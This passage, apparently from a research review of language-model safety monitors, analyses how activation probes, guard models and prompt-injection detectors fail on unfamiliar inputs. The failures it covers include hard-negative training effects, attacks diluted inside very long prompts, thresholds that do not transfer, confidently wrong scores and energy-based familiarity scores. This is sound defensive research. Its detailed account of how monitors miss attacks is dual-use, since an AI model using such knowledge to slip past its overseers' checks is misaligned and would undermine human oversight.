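| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 87% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 76% |
| As many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 83% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 60% |
| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 56% |
| All additions | 17% | 11% | 58% |

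Training on twins reduced false alarms on twins much more than training on the same number of harmless moments from other positions in the conversation. It did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, and a probe needed both kinds of negative to avoid both kinds of false alarm.

Look-alikes caused most of the lost detection in new applications. On their own, they cut the share of plain-text attacks flagged from 87% to 60%. A possible explanation is that each look-alike puts text where it doesn't belong, such as a meeting notice inside a bill, and is labelled safe, so the probe may learn to give less weight to out-of-place text. In a seen application, the probe can still recognise familiar kinds of malicious request, and AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's account within each application. Those details are missing in a new application, where out-of-place text might have been the best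 remaining clue. This would be an instance of the problem Joshi and He described, in which training discounts a useful feature because the edits leave it unchanged. Kale and Vishwanath did not test this explanation.

### Better ranking with fewer attacks flagged

In new applications, matched negatives made the probes better at ranking plain-text attacks above clean twins, but the probes flagged fewer of those attacks. To see how both can happen, suppose a probe scores two attacks at 0.95 and 0.8, and their clean twins at 0.9 and 0.7. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible attack-twin pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 flags all four inputs. Suppose that after retraining, the attacks score 0.6 and 0.4 and the twins score 0.3 and 0.1. The AUROC rises to 1, but the same threshold now misses the attack that scores 0.4.

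The standard probe's 95% also overstates how well it detects attacks, because at the same threshold it flagged 70% of clean twins, which contain no attack. Much of its apparent success came from flagging most inputs at that point in the conversation, whether or not they contained an attack.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed attacks, but a developer has to choose the new threshold before seeing any attacks in the new application. Kale and Vishwanath tried two ways of choosing it and measured success on the attacks that the agent carried out, which matter most.

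| Threshold flags 1% of normal tool outputs in... | Standard probe | New classifier, usual data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| the training applications | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| the new application | 87% | 82% | 74% |

Matched negatives helped when the threshold came from the training applications but hurt when it was set on the new application's own traffic. Kale and Vishwanath explain that the second threshold is so strict that most clean twins score below it, so the standard probe's shortcuts do little harm, while most successful attacks still score above it.

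The threshold set on the training applications also did not produce the intended false-positive rate in new applications. There, the probes trained with matched negatives flagged 1% to 7% of normal tool outputs, depending on the model, and the standard probes flagged 2% to 11%. Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini had a related problem with conversations much longer than those in training.

Results varied widely between models around these medians. With a threshold that allowed 5% of clean twins to be flagged, the standard probe for Gemma-4-31B caught 30% of attacks in new applications, and the probe trained with matched negatives caught 82%. For Qwen3.5-9B the share rose only from 23% to 31%, and for both Nemotron models it fell slightly. When the threshold was set on the new application's traffic, though, most of the attacks that the matched-negative probe missed were ones the agent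 itself had ignored, and this was true for all six models.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on the words of the latest tool output, with the same matched negatives, and it had an even bigger problem with thresholds. In new applications it ranked the formatted attacks above their twins almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of the plain-text attacks in the median case. Training without matched negatives did not improve its results on the plain-text attacks. Words that never occurred in training don't affect its score, just as failed function calls didn't affect the score of the three-feature monitor.

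### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference between the two studies is how closely the tests resembled the hard negatives. Kale and Vishwanath tested on new applications with different tools, data and tasks, but built the test cases the same way as the training cases. The test look-alikes used the same block of text, and their harmless notices came from the other half of the same pool of 80 sentences. Shire and Kim's public prompts had no such connection to the 419 curated hard negatives.

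One of Kale and Vishwanath's tests supports this explanation. They put harmless notices into two other attack formats, one of which begins with "TODO:". The probe had seen these formats in attacks but never in harmless text. When trained with matched negatives, it flagged 49% of these notices in seen applications and 21% in new ones, compared with 11% and 10% for notices in the format of the matched negatives. Without matched negatives, the probe flagged 92% and 69% of the notices in the other formats. So the benefit extended to those formats, but a good part of it was lost.

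How the negatives are built probably matters too. Each of Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes shares its format with an attack, so the probe can't use the format to decide that a text is safe. Shire and Kim did not pair their hard negatives with attacks in this way, so their detectors could have learned to treat the style of the curated prompts as a sign of safety, much as Karne's guard model did with indirect phrasing. That would explain why their error rate was near zero on curated prompts and almost unchanged elsewhere, but these results don't prove it.

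The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the 419 hard negatives were about 1.5% of Shire and Kim's training set and look-alikes were roughly 2% to 3% of Kale and Vishwanath's. The classifiers also differ, since fine-tuning DeBERTa changes the whole network while training a linear probe leaves the monitored model unchanged. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

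### Unfamiliar harmless inputs and unfamiliar attacks

Both experiments are more informative about harmless inputs than about attacks. Shire and Kim's public prompts show that a monitor can still be confidently wrong about harmless text from a new source. Kale and Vishwanath's probes did much better on harmless text in new applications, but this doesn't mean they detected the applications were new. With matched negatives, the probes flagged fewer clean twins in new applications than in seen ones (6% against 17%), fewer harmless instructions (15% against 33%) and fewer plain-text attacks (58% against 96%). Kale and Vishwanath report lower scores overall in new applications. A lower harm score marks an input as safer, so it is a poor signal that the input is unfamiliar.

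Shire and Kim have only indirect evidence on unfamiliar attacks. They tested the detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them harmless and half containing injections that a language model had written in the field's vocabulary. After hard-negative training, F1 on these texts fell from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT, but it stayed the same on familiar data. The drop could come from missed attacks, false alarms or both. Even before hard-negative training, DistilBERT caught only 44% of the attacks in programming texts and flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts, although the latter figure varied widely between training runs.

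A third experiment shows how much the results depend on the data used to set the threshold. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained linear text detectors for email assistants. A detector trained without hard negatives flagged 65.2% of NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. When they added part of NotInject to the training data, the detector flagged only 0.6% of the rest. On BIPIA, a familiar set of attacks, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.73, but AUROC didn't fall. The drop to 0.6% resembles Shire and Kim's result on curated prompts, and it reveals little about performance on other sources because the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

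Hashmi and colleagues then built a larger system that also checks whether an email asks for something the user didn't request. They used NotInject prompts, which are harmless but resemble attacks, to set a strict threshold so that the system would rarely flag such prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 2.1% of NotInject but caught only 2.3% of 1,272 attacks from an Nvidia dataset it had not trained on. A version with a more lenient threshold and no check on user requests caught all of those attacks but flagged 28% of NotInject. That perfect detection rate is hard to interpret because the Nvidia dataset contains no harmless examples, so the system may have flagged any input of that kind, harmful or not. When Hashmi and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose language model, to act as a judge, it caught 75% of the same attacks and flagged less than 2% of NotInject, so most of the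 attacks were recognisable.

Hard-negative training alone can't be blamed for the missed attacks. In a separate comparison, again with a strict threshold, Hashmi and colleagues trained the system with and without NotInject prompts. The average F1 across five benchmarks was 0.45 with them and 0.04 without them. When a detector gives high scores to harmless look-alikes, the threshold has to be very high to avoid flagging them, and most attacks then fall below it too. Training on hard negatives lowers the look-alikes' scores, so the threshold can be lower. But a threshold that works for the look-alikes in one collection can still be far too high for attacks from another.

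### The missing before-and-after test

None of these experiments measured an OOD score. The direct test would be to train a safety monitor with and without hard negatives and compare how well each version separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, trained a filter to decide whether a question is within the scope of an assistant for obstetrics and gynaecology. They created difficult out-of-scope questions by moving ordinary ones to another specialty, for example by replacing "uterus" with "prostate". A filter trained without such questions was only slightly better than guessing at telling them from in-scope ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59. Adding them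 to the training data raised the AUROC to about 0.95.

These figures suggest that a particular type of negative is essential for handling the hard cases, although Shankar and colleagues write in their abstract that none is. But the same rewriting procedure produced both the training and test questions, so the result may be as specific to one style as Shire and Kim's was.

The same experiment also shows that a detector trained on difficult negatives alone can do poorly on easy ones. With both kinds in training, the AUROC on easy questions was above 0.98. When Shankar and colleagues left out the easy negatives, which came from public sets of medical and general questions, it fell to between 0.63 and 0.66. A simple method that needs no negatives, and measures how close a question is to known in-scope questions, reached 0.998 on the easy questions and 0.855 on the difficult ones.

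These results don't settle the question for safety monitors, because Shankar and colleagues labelled their difficult questions "out of scope", which makes them borderline outliers rather than hard negatives.

Training an activation probe on hard negatives doesn't change the monitored model, which produces the hidden states the probe reads. An OOD score that measures the distance between an input's hidden state and a fixed set of reference examples will therefore be exactly the same before and after training. It changes only if the developer adds the hard negatives to the reference set, which would make inputs close to them count as more familiar. Fine-tuning a guard model on hard negatives does change its hidden states, so the distances could become more or less informative, and only an experiment could show which.

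## How do monitors behave when their inputs change?

When a monitor misjudges an unfamiliar input, a harm score near 0.5 at least gives the developer a reason to send the input to a person or a stronger model. A score near 0 or 1 gives no such warning, and in most of the experiments below, the monitors failed with scores near 0 or 1. Some still ranked attacks above harmless inputs and failed only because their thresholds had been set using different data.

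### Short training prompts, million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues trained activation probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included two kinds of hard negatives: short security questions and multi-turn conversations that never become malicious. Every test set differed in some way from the training and validation data. For example, none of the ordinary harmless prompts used for validation were about coding, but all of those used for testing were.

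The biggest change was in length. Kramár and colleagues took short requests, some harmful and some harmless, and surrounded each with open-source code until the prompt neared Gemini's limit of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept these long prompts out of the training data because of the computation required. Two other test sets contained attacks altered with publicly known jailbreak techniques and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

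The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted as a judge. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, and the attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. The windowed probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and the plain-maximum probe uses the highest-scoring individual tokens.

| Test set | Linear | Attention | Windowed | Plain maximum | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
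|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives | 11% | 10% | 7% | 17% | 14% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8% | 3% | 11% | 70% | 20% |
| Long prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 44% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 14% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63% | 36% | 26% | 2.7% | 14% |
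| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 43% | 42% | 4% | 21% |
| Long attacks | 99% | 88% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

The attention probe handled short prompts well. It flagged 10% of the short hard negatives and missed 10% of the short attacks. On long prompts it missed 88% of attacks and flagged no harmless prompts at all, so it was labelling nearly everything as safe. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but their own error table shows the opposite.)

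Some of the smaller differences mean little. The percentages for multi-turn hard negatives are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations. If so, the gap between 3% and 11% is five conversations.

Kramár and colleagues trained every probe with hard negatives, so the study can't show whether hard negatives improved or worsened any of these results. Their breakdown of 3,175 training examples doesn't give a separate number for hard negatives. The table does show that a probe trained with hard negatives can still miss almost every attack of an unfamiliar length.

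### How length hides an attack

The cause is signal dilution. Suppose a probe gives each attack token a 4 and each ordinary token a −2 (these numbers are invented). A short prompt with 60 attack tokens and 40 ordinary ones averages 1.6, which corresponds to a harm score of 0.83. Adding 900,000 tokens of ordinary code lowers the average to −1.9996 and the harm score to 0.12, which is also the score for code with no attack in it.

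An attention probe can give the attack tokens more weight. In its simplest form, it computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is the value of token *j* and *a<sub>j</sub>* determines its weight. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is 6 higher for attack tokens than for ordinary ones, each attack token counts about 400 times as much. In the short prompt, the attack then has 99.8% of the total weight, and the harm score is 0.98. In the long prompt, 900,000 ordinary tokens outweigh it anyway. The attack's share of the weight falls to 2.6% and the harm score to 0.14.

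In both cases the score settles close to that of ordinary code, well below 0.5. The probe assigns a probability of about 87% that the prompt is safe. Kramár and colleagues published error rates but not scores, so the confidence of the real misses can only be inferred from the formula.

The windowed probe avoids dilution by applying the same weighted average to ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest result:

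$$f = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}$$

Any window that lies entirely within the attack has an average of 4, so the harm score is 0.98 however much code surrounds the attack. But a long harmless prompt has many windows that could cause a false alarm. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, and the windows were independent, a prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of a false alarm. The plain-maximum probe has this problem and flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out most isolated spikes, so the windowed probe flagged only 1.2% of these prompts while missing 3% of the long attacks.

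Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well. The probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. Both solutions required knowing in advance that length would be a problem. The windowed probe was no better than the ordinary attention probe at catching attacks rewritten as stories, because the rewriting changes the wording of the attack itself.

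### A change that did less damage

Probes can also perform well on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations with potentially serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and conversations with tool use. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.92.

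The monitors rank texts well, but their performance is less impressive at a strict threshold. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

The change in this experiment was easier to handle than the one in the Gemini study, partly because no text was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The evidence was also spread throughout each text, since whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole context. A simple average therefore worked nearly as well as attention, while windowed maxima did worse on most datasets. The result was reversed for long attacks, where all the evidence was in one short passage.

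The test data were also cleaner than real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, discarded those rated 4 to 7, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. Discarding the middle ratings removed the borderline cases, on which a monitor is most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so the probes could do well by learning its particular standard for high stakes. That standard was at least reasonable, because GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human reviewers 87% of the time.

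The training data may also have helped. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with instructions to make the two as similar as their situations allowed. In one pair, an anxious resident asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste illegally, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The low-stakes text serves a similar purpose to a matched negative, though it differs from its partner in much more than the harmful part. McKenzie and colleagues also removed examples in which single words gave away the label.

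The researchers didn't train a probe without these precautions, so the value of the pairs is unknown. The probe still relied too much on some words. It labelled a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed the label when the researchers deleted "emergency".

Other probes have done far worse on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Some fell to near zero, well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between two labels, because they consistently put inputs on the wrong side of the threshold.

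### Calibration across datasets

A guard model's stated confidence can be roughly right on one dataset and badly wrong on another. In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, whether they were right or wrong.

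The averages hide large differences between datasets. The first version of Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9% on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI and 68% on harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 can be high when calibration is poor because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

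Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling. They chose the constant *T* on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. For Llama Guard, the calibration error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on HarmBench. They then tried contextual calibration, which measures how a guard model scores an empty input and corrects for that bias. It needs no labelled data, and it slightly lowered the average calibration error for five of the six guard models that classify prompts, but it raised the error for the sixth, WildGuard, from 14.4% to 24.1%.

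Calibration has improved in newer guard models but is still a problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best-calibrated model, LLaDA-Guard, had an average calibration error of 8.75%. Some of the most accurate classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, had higher calibration errors and made more of their mistakes with over 90% confidence. Adding a second model trained to estimate whether the guard's verdict is correct doesn't solve the problem either. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best such model still had a calibration error of about 21% on 13 datasets held out of training.

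### Are the misses really confident?

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three public detectors of prompt injection (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2). Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one collection, then kept it fixed for other kinds of input, including jailbreak prompts and instructions hidden in emails and tables. Some hidden instructions inserted scams or misinformation. Others, called hijacks, made the model do something unrequested, such as answer in code or another language.

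The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, but their average confidence that a missed attack was safe was always between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas treats this as the main result. It's less informative than it looks, because the thresholds were only 0.028, 0.021 and 0.004. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so even at the highest threshold, the confidence on every miss had to be above 0.97.

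The average score of all attacks, caught and missed, is better evidence. It equals one minus the calibration error that Biswas calculates on attacks alone. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, it was 0.94 for jailbreak prompts, 0.23 for the original collection of injections, 0.09 for hidden scams and misinformation, and 0.003 for hidden hijacks. The threshold can't explain scores this low. The detector rated most hidden attacks as almost certainly harmless.

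The monitor also missed 53% of attacks from the original collection, so it often gave attacks low scores even before the inputs changed. A confident "safe" therefore doesn't mean that an input is familiar.

An ordinary calibration check can easily fail to reveal all this. On the hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone but only 0.062 when Biswas included the harmless documents. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up 7.2% of the inputs and could add only about 0.072 × 0.907, or 0.065, to the overall error. If a detector confidently misses *m* attacks among *N* inputs, those misses add at most *m*/*N* to the calibration error. With ten times as many harmless documents, all scored correctly near zero, the same misses would produce an error of about 0.007. Attacks are usually rare in real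 traffic, so a low calibration error there is very weak evidence that a detector scores attacks correctly.

### Thresholds on new traffic

Some misses happen simply because the threshold is too high for the new kind of input. Biswas also used a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a detector. It ranked hidden hijacks above harmless documents well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but missed 80% of the hijacks at the fixed threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, a tenth of the intended rate, so the threshold was too high. ProtectAI-v2 had the opposite problem. Its threshold, set in the same way, was far too low for harmless documents, and it flagged 40% of them. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because ProtectAI-v2 ranked the hidden hijacks slightly worse than guessing.

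In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors stay within a set false-positive rate when the source of harmless prompts changes. They applied five detectors to each of four language models. Four of the detectors read the model's internal states or gradients, and the fifth uses how improbable the text is. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 harmless instructions from Dolly, a curated collection. Then they measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' conversations.

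On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The table shows results for a linear probe, including the average share of attacks it flagged across 12 types of jailbreak. The last column uses a new threshold, set to flag 5% of a separate sample of ToxicChat prompts.

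| Monitored model | Harmless ToxicChat flagged | Harmless WildChat flagged | Attacks flagged | Attacks flagged, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The new threshold brought the false positive rate back to roughly 5% or less, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. Its high detection rates had depended on flagging three or four times as many harmless prompts as intended.

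Chance variation in a sample of 200 prompts could push the true rate of flagged harmless prompts up to about 9%. Most results were above that, so the small sample isn't the main reason for the high rates. MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead of Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better between the two collections of real conversations than from Dolly to either of them.

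A quarter of the linear probe's 800 harmless training examples were hard negatives from OR-Bench, a collection of difficult harmless prompts. They didn't keep the false-positive rate stable on real traffic, but there was no comparison probe trained without them to show whether the rate would otherwise have been even higher. Another 300 of the harmless examples came from Dolly, and these probably raised the false-positive rate. Harmless Dolly prompts scored lower than prompts from real users, so a threshold based on them was too low for real traffic.

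Here, unfamiliar harmless prompts got higher harm scores than familiar ones. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiment with new applications, harm scores generally fell. A developer therefore can't assume that harm scores will always shift in one direction when inputs are unfamiliar.

The same problem appears in quite different monitors. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity monitor for AI agents. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models, but on new legitimate tasks it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For models that process images and text, *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports false-positive rates of up to 79% when a threshold meant to give 5% was set on one safety dataset and used on another.

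### Good ranking, poor detection

Even a threshold set on the right traffic can miss nearly all attacks of a given type. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one type of jailbreak against Llama-3, but with thresholds set on ToxicChat it caught only 0.2% of those attacks. This can happen if, for example, every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts is higher than every attack's score, so the monitor catches none of them. It would catch all of them if the threshold were lowered to flag 9% of harmless prompts.

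Something similar happened with the same type of jailbreak against Llama-2. MTK caught 11% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. With a target of 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that use a model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their AUROCs were as high as 0.96.

This is also a reason for caution about McKenzie and colleagues' result. Their AUROC of about 0.92 means that high-stakes conversations usually scored higher than low-stakes ones. But they measured recall at the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the test datasets themselves, so they didn't test whether a threshold chosen on the training data would still work.

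### New hidden states from old prompts

An activation probe's inputs also change when developers update the model it monitors, even if users keep sending the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept linear probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the monitored models with updated versions. They studied 16 updates in 18 tests, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the tests where the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved.

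If harmless scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at a threshold *T* is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A threshold for a 1% rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the rate becomes 15%. Attacks and harmless prompts move up together, so their order and the AUROC stay the same.

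Real updates aren't always this simple, but Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation of the new scores explained most of the damage. A model based on those two numbers estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests. It did so in 77% of the 22 tests where the rate changed substantially.

Rankings can even carry over to a different model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how far its hidden states are from those of a fixed set of example texts. When probes that use these distances were moved to a new model, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC's margin above chance. (For a probe with an AUROC of 0.90, that means at least 0.84.) Transfer was much weaker for some tasks, including some where a probe trained on the new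 model did well.

A threshold problem caused by an update is easy to repair. The developer runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them, which requires no new labels. In the first half of Shire and Kim's tests, this restored the intended false-positive rate every time. The stored prompts can also reveal the problem. A check based on the prompts' new scores detected 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 2%.

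This works because the prompts stay the same and only the model changes. If the traffic changes instead, the stored prompts will score exactly as they did before, so the check won't detect the change. The developer first has to notice that the traffic is new, and then needs a sample of the new harmless traffic.

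## What can energy scores tell a monitor about unfamiliar inputs?

A developer who wants to detect unfamiliar inputs could start with the energy score, which turns a classifier's logits into an out-of-distribution (OOD) score with almost no extra computation. It has done well on many image benchmarks, but it is much less useful for a monitor with only one or two logits.

### From softmax to energy

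The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any label. A low MSP counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. For a monitor, the MSP is the larger of the harm score and one minus the harm score.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logits *z<sub>1</sub>*, ..., *z<sub>K</sub>* of the *K* labels directly:

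$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Low energy is supposed to mean that an input is familiar, and high energy that it is unfamiliar.

Suppose a monitor gives one input a "safe" logit of 2 and an "unsafe" logit of −2, and gives another input logits of 12 and 8. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 in both cases, so both inputs get a harm score of 0.02. Their energies are −2.02 and −12.02. The energies differ because something about the second input raised both logits by 10, which softmax ignores.

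The two scores are closely related:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit. The log of MSP is the sum of these two values, and Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that the two tendencies partly cancel, which makes MSP a poor OOD score. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

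### Monitors with one logit

An activation probe typically has a single logit *z*, which it converts into a harm score *h*. To compute an energy, one can use *z* alone, set the missing second logit to zero, or split *z* into logits of *z*/2 for "unsafe" and −*z*/2 for "safe". All three choices give the same harm score.

| Harm score | Energy, one logit | Energy, second logit zero | Energy, split logits |
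|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.89 | −0.02 | −1.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.98 | −3.89 | −3.91 | −1.97 |

Energy is −*z* in the first version and log(1 − *h*) in the second. Both fall as the harm score rises, so a detector that flags high energy would flag the inputs with the lowest harm scores. In the third version, energy depends only on how far the harm score is from 0.5, which makes it another measure of confidence. None of the three adds any information to the harm score.

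### Monitors with two logits

With two logits there is room for extra information. Let *m* be the average of the two logits and *d* the difference between them. Then

$$E(x) = -m - \log\left(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}\right)$$

The second term depends only on *d*, and so does the harm score. Anything that energy adds must therefore come from *m*.

Training gives *m* no reason to measure familiarity. The cross-entropy loss for an input with the correct label *y* is

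$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Adding a constant *c* to both logits lowers the first term by *c* and raises the second by *c*, so the loss stays the same but the energy falls by *c*. The constant can differ for each input, so two monitors could give identical harm scores to every text yet assign high energy to completely different texts. The same holds for a guard model that computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, if the constant is added to all of them.

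*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses an extra degree of freedom in a classifier's logits to define a probability density over inputs, with low energy where the density is high. Liu, Owens and colleagues rely on the same connection when they describe energy as aligned with the density of the data. But the density defined by the logits may not match the true density of the data, because cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities the classifier gives to labels.

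In a probe with two outputs, each training example pushes the two sets of weights by equal amounts in opposite directions. The examples therefore don't change the sum of the weights, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero. If the sum reaches zero, *m* is the same for every input and energy again measures only confidence. Hard negatives don't change this, because their pushes are also equal and opposite. Fine-tuning a whole guard model can change *m* by changing the hidden states, but the loss still doesn't reward the model for giving unfamiliar inputs a lower *m*.

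The three-feature monitor from earlier shows what this means for hard-negative training. With its logit split in two, so that *m* is zero, its energies are as follows:

| Input | Energy before hard negatives | Energy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless chat | −2.02 | −2.02 |
| Harmless look-alike | −0.69 | −1.55 |
| Ten failed function calls | −2.02 | −2.02 |
| Harmful request, three times the usual strength | −4.00 | −7.00 |

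The ten failed calls have exactly the same energy as an ordinary chat, both before and after training. The unusually strong request is also unfamiliar, yet it has the lowest energy of the four inputs, and hard-negative training lowers it further. An energy detector would therefore rate it as the most familiar input in the table. Hein and colleagues proved this kind of overconfidence for inputs far from the training data, and the energy score has the same problem here.

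### Training the energy directly

Liu, Owens and colleagues also proposed a way to make energy depend on familiarity. They fine-tune the classifier on its normal training data together with a collection of outliers, and add a second loss to the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\bigr]$$

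Here 𝔼<sub>in</sub> is the average over the training data and 𝔼<sub>out</sub> is the average over the outliers. The first term penalises a familiar input if its energy is above the margin *m*<sub>in</sub>, and the second penalises an outlier if its energy is below *m*<sub>out</sub>. For CIFAR-10, the margins were −23 and −5. A familiar image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its margin, so its penalty is 3², or 9. An outlier with an energy of −11 is 6 below its margin, so its penalty is 6², or 36. An outlier with an energy of −2 gets no penalty. The researchers multiplied this loss by 0.1 before adding it to the cross-entropy.

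A monitor with two logits could satisfy both terms without changing any harm scores, by raising both logits equally on familiar inputs and lowering both equally on outliers. A monitor with one logit can't do this, because if its energy is −*z*, lowering the energy of a harmless training example raises its harm score.

The outliers determine where the energy goes up. Without them, the classifier could satisfy the first term by adding a large constant to both logits for every input, familiar or not. Training on outliers forces it to raise their energy, but the loss contains no term for any other unfamiliar input. If a developer used protein sequences as outliers, the monitor might learn to give them high energy and still give low energy to a chat with a failed function call. Hard negatives would count as familiar training data, so the first term would push their energy down.

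To compare methods, researchers often use FPR@95. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. (This share is called the false positive rate because familiar inputs are conventionally counted as positives.) Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. The table shows the averages that Liu, Owens and colleagues reported over six collections of unfamiliar images, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

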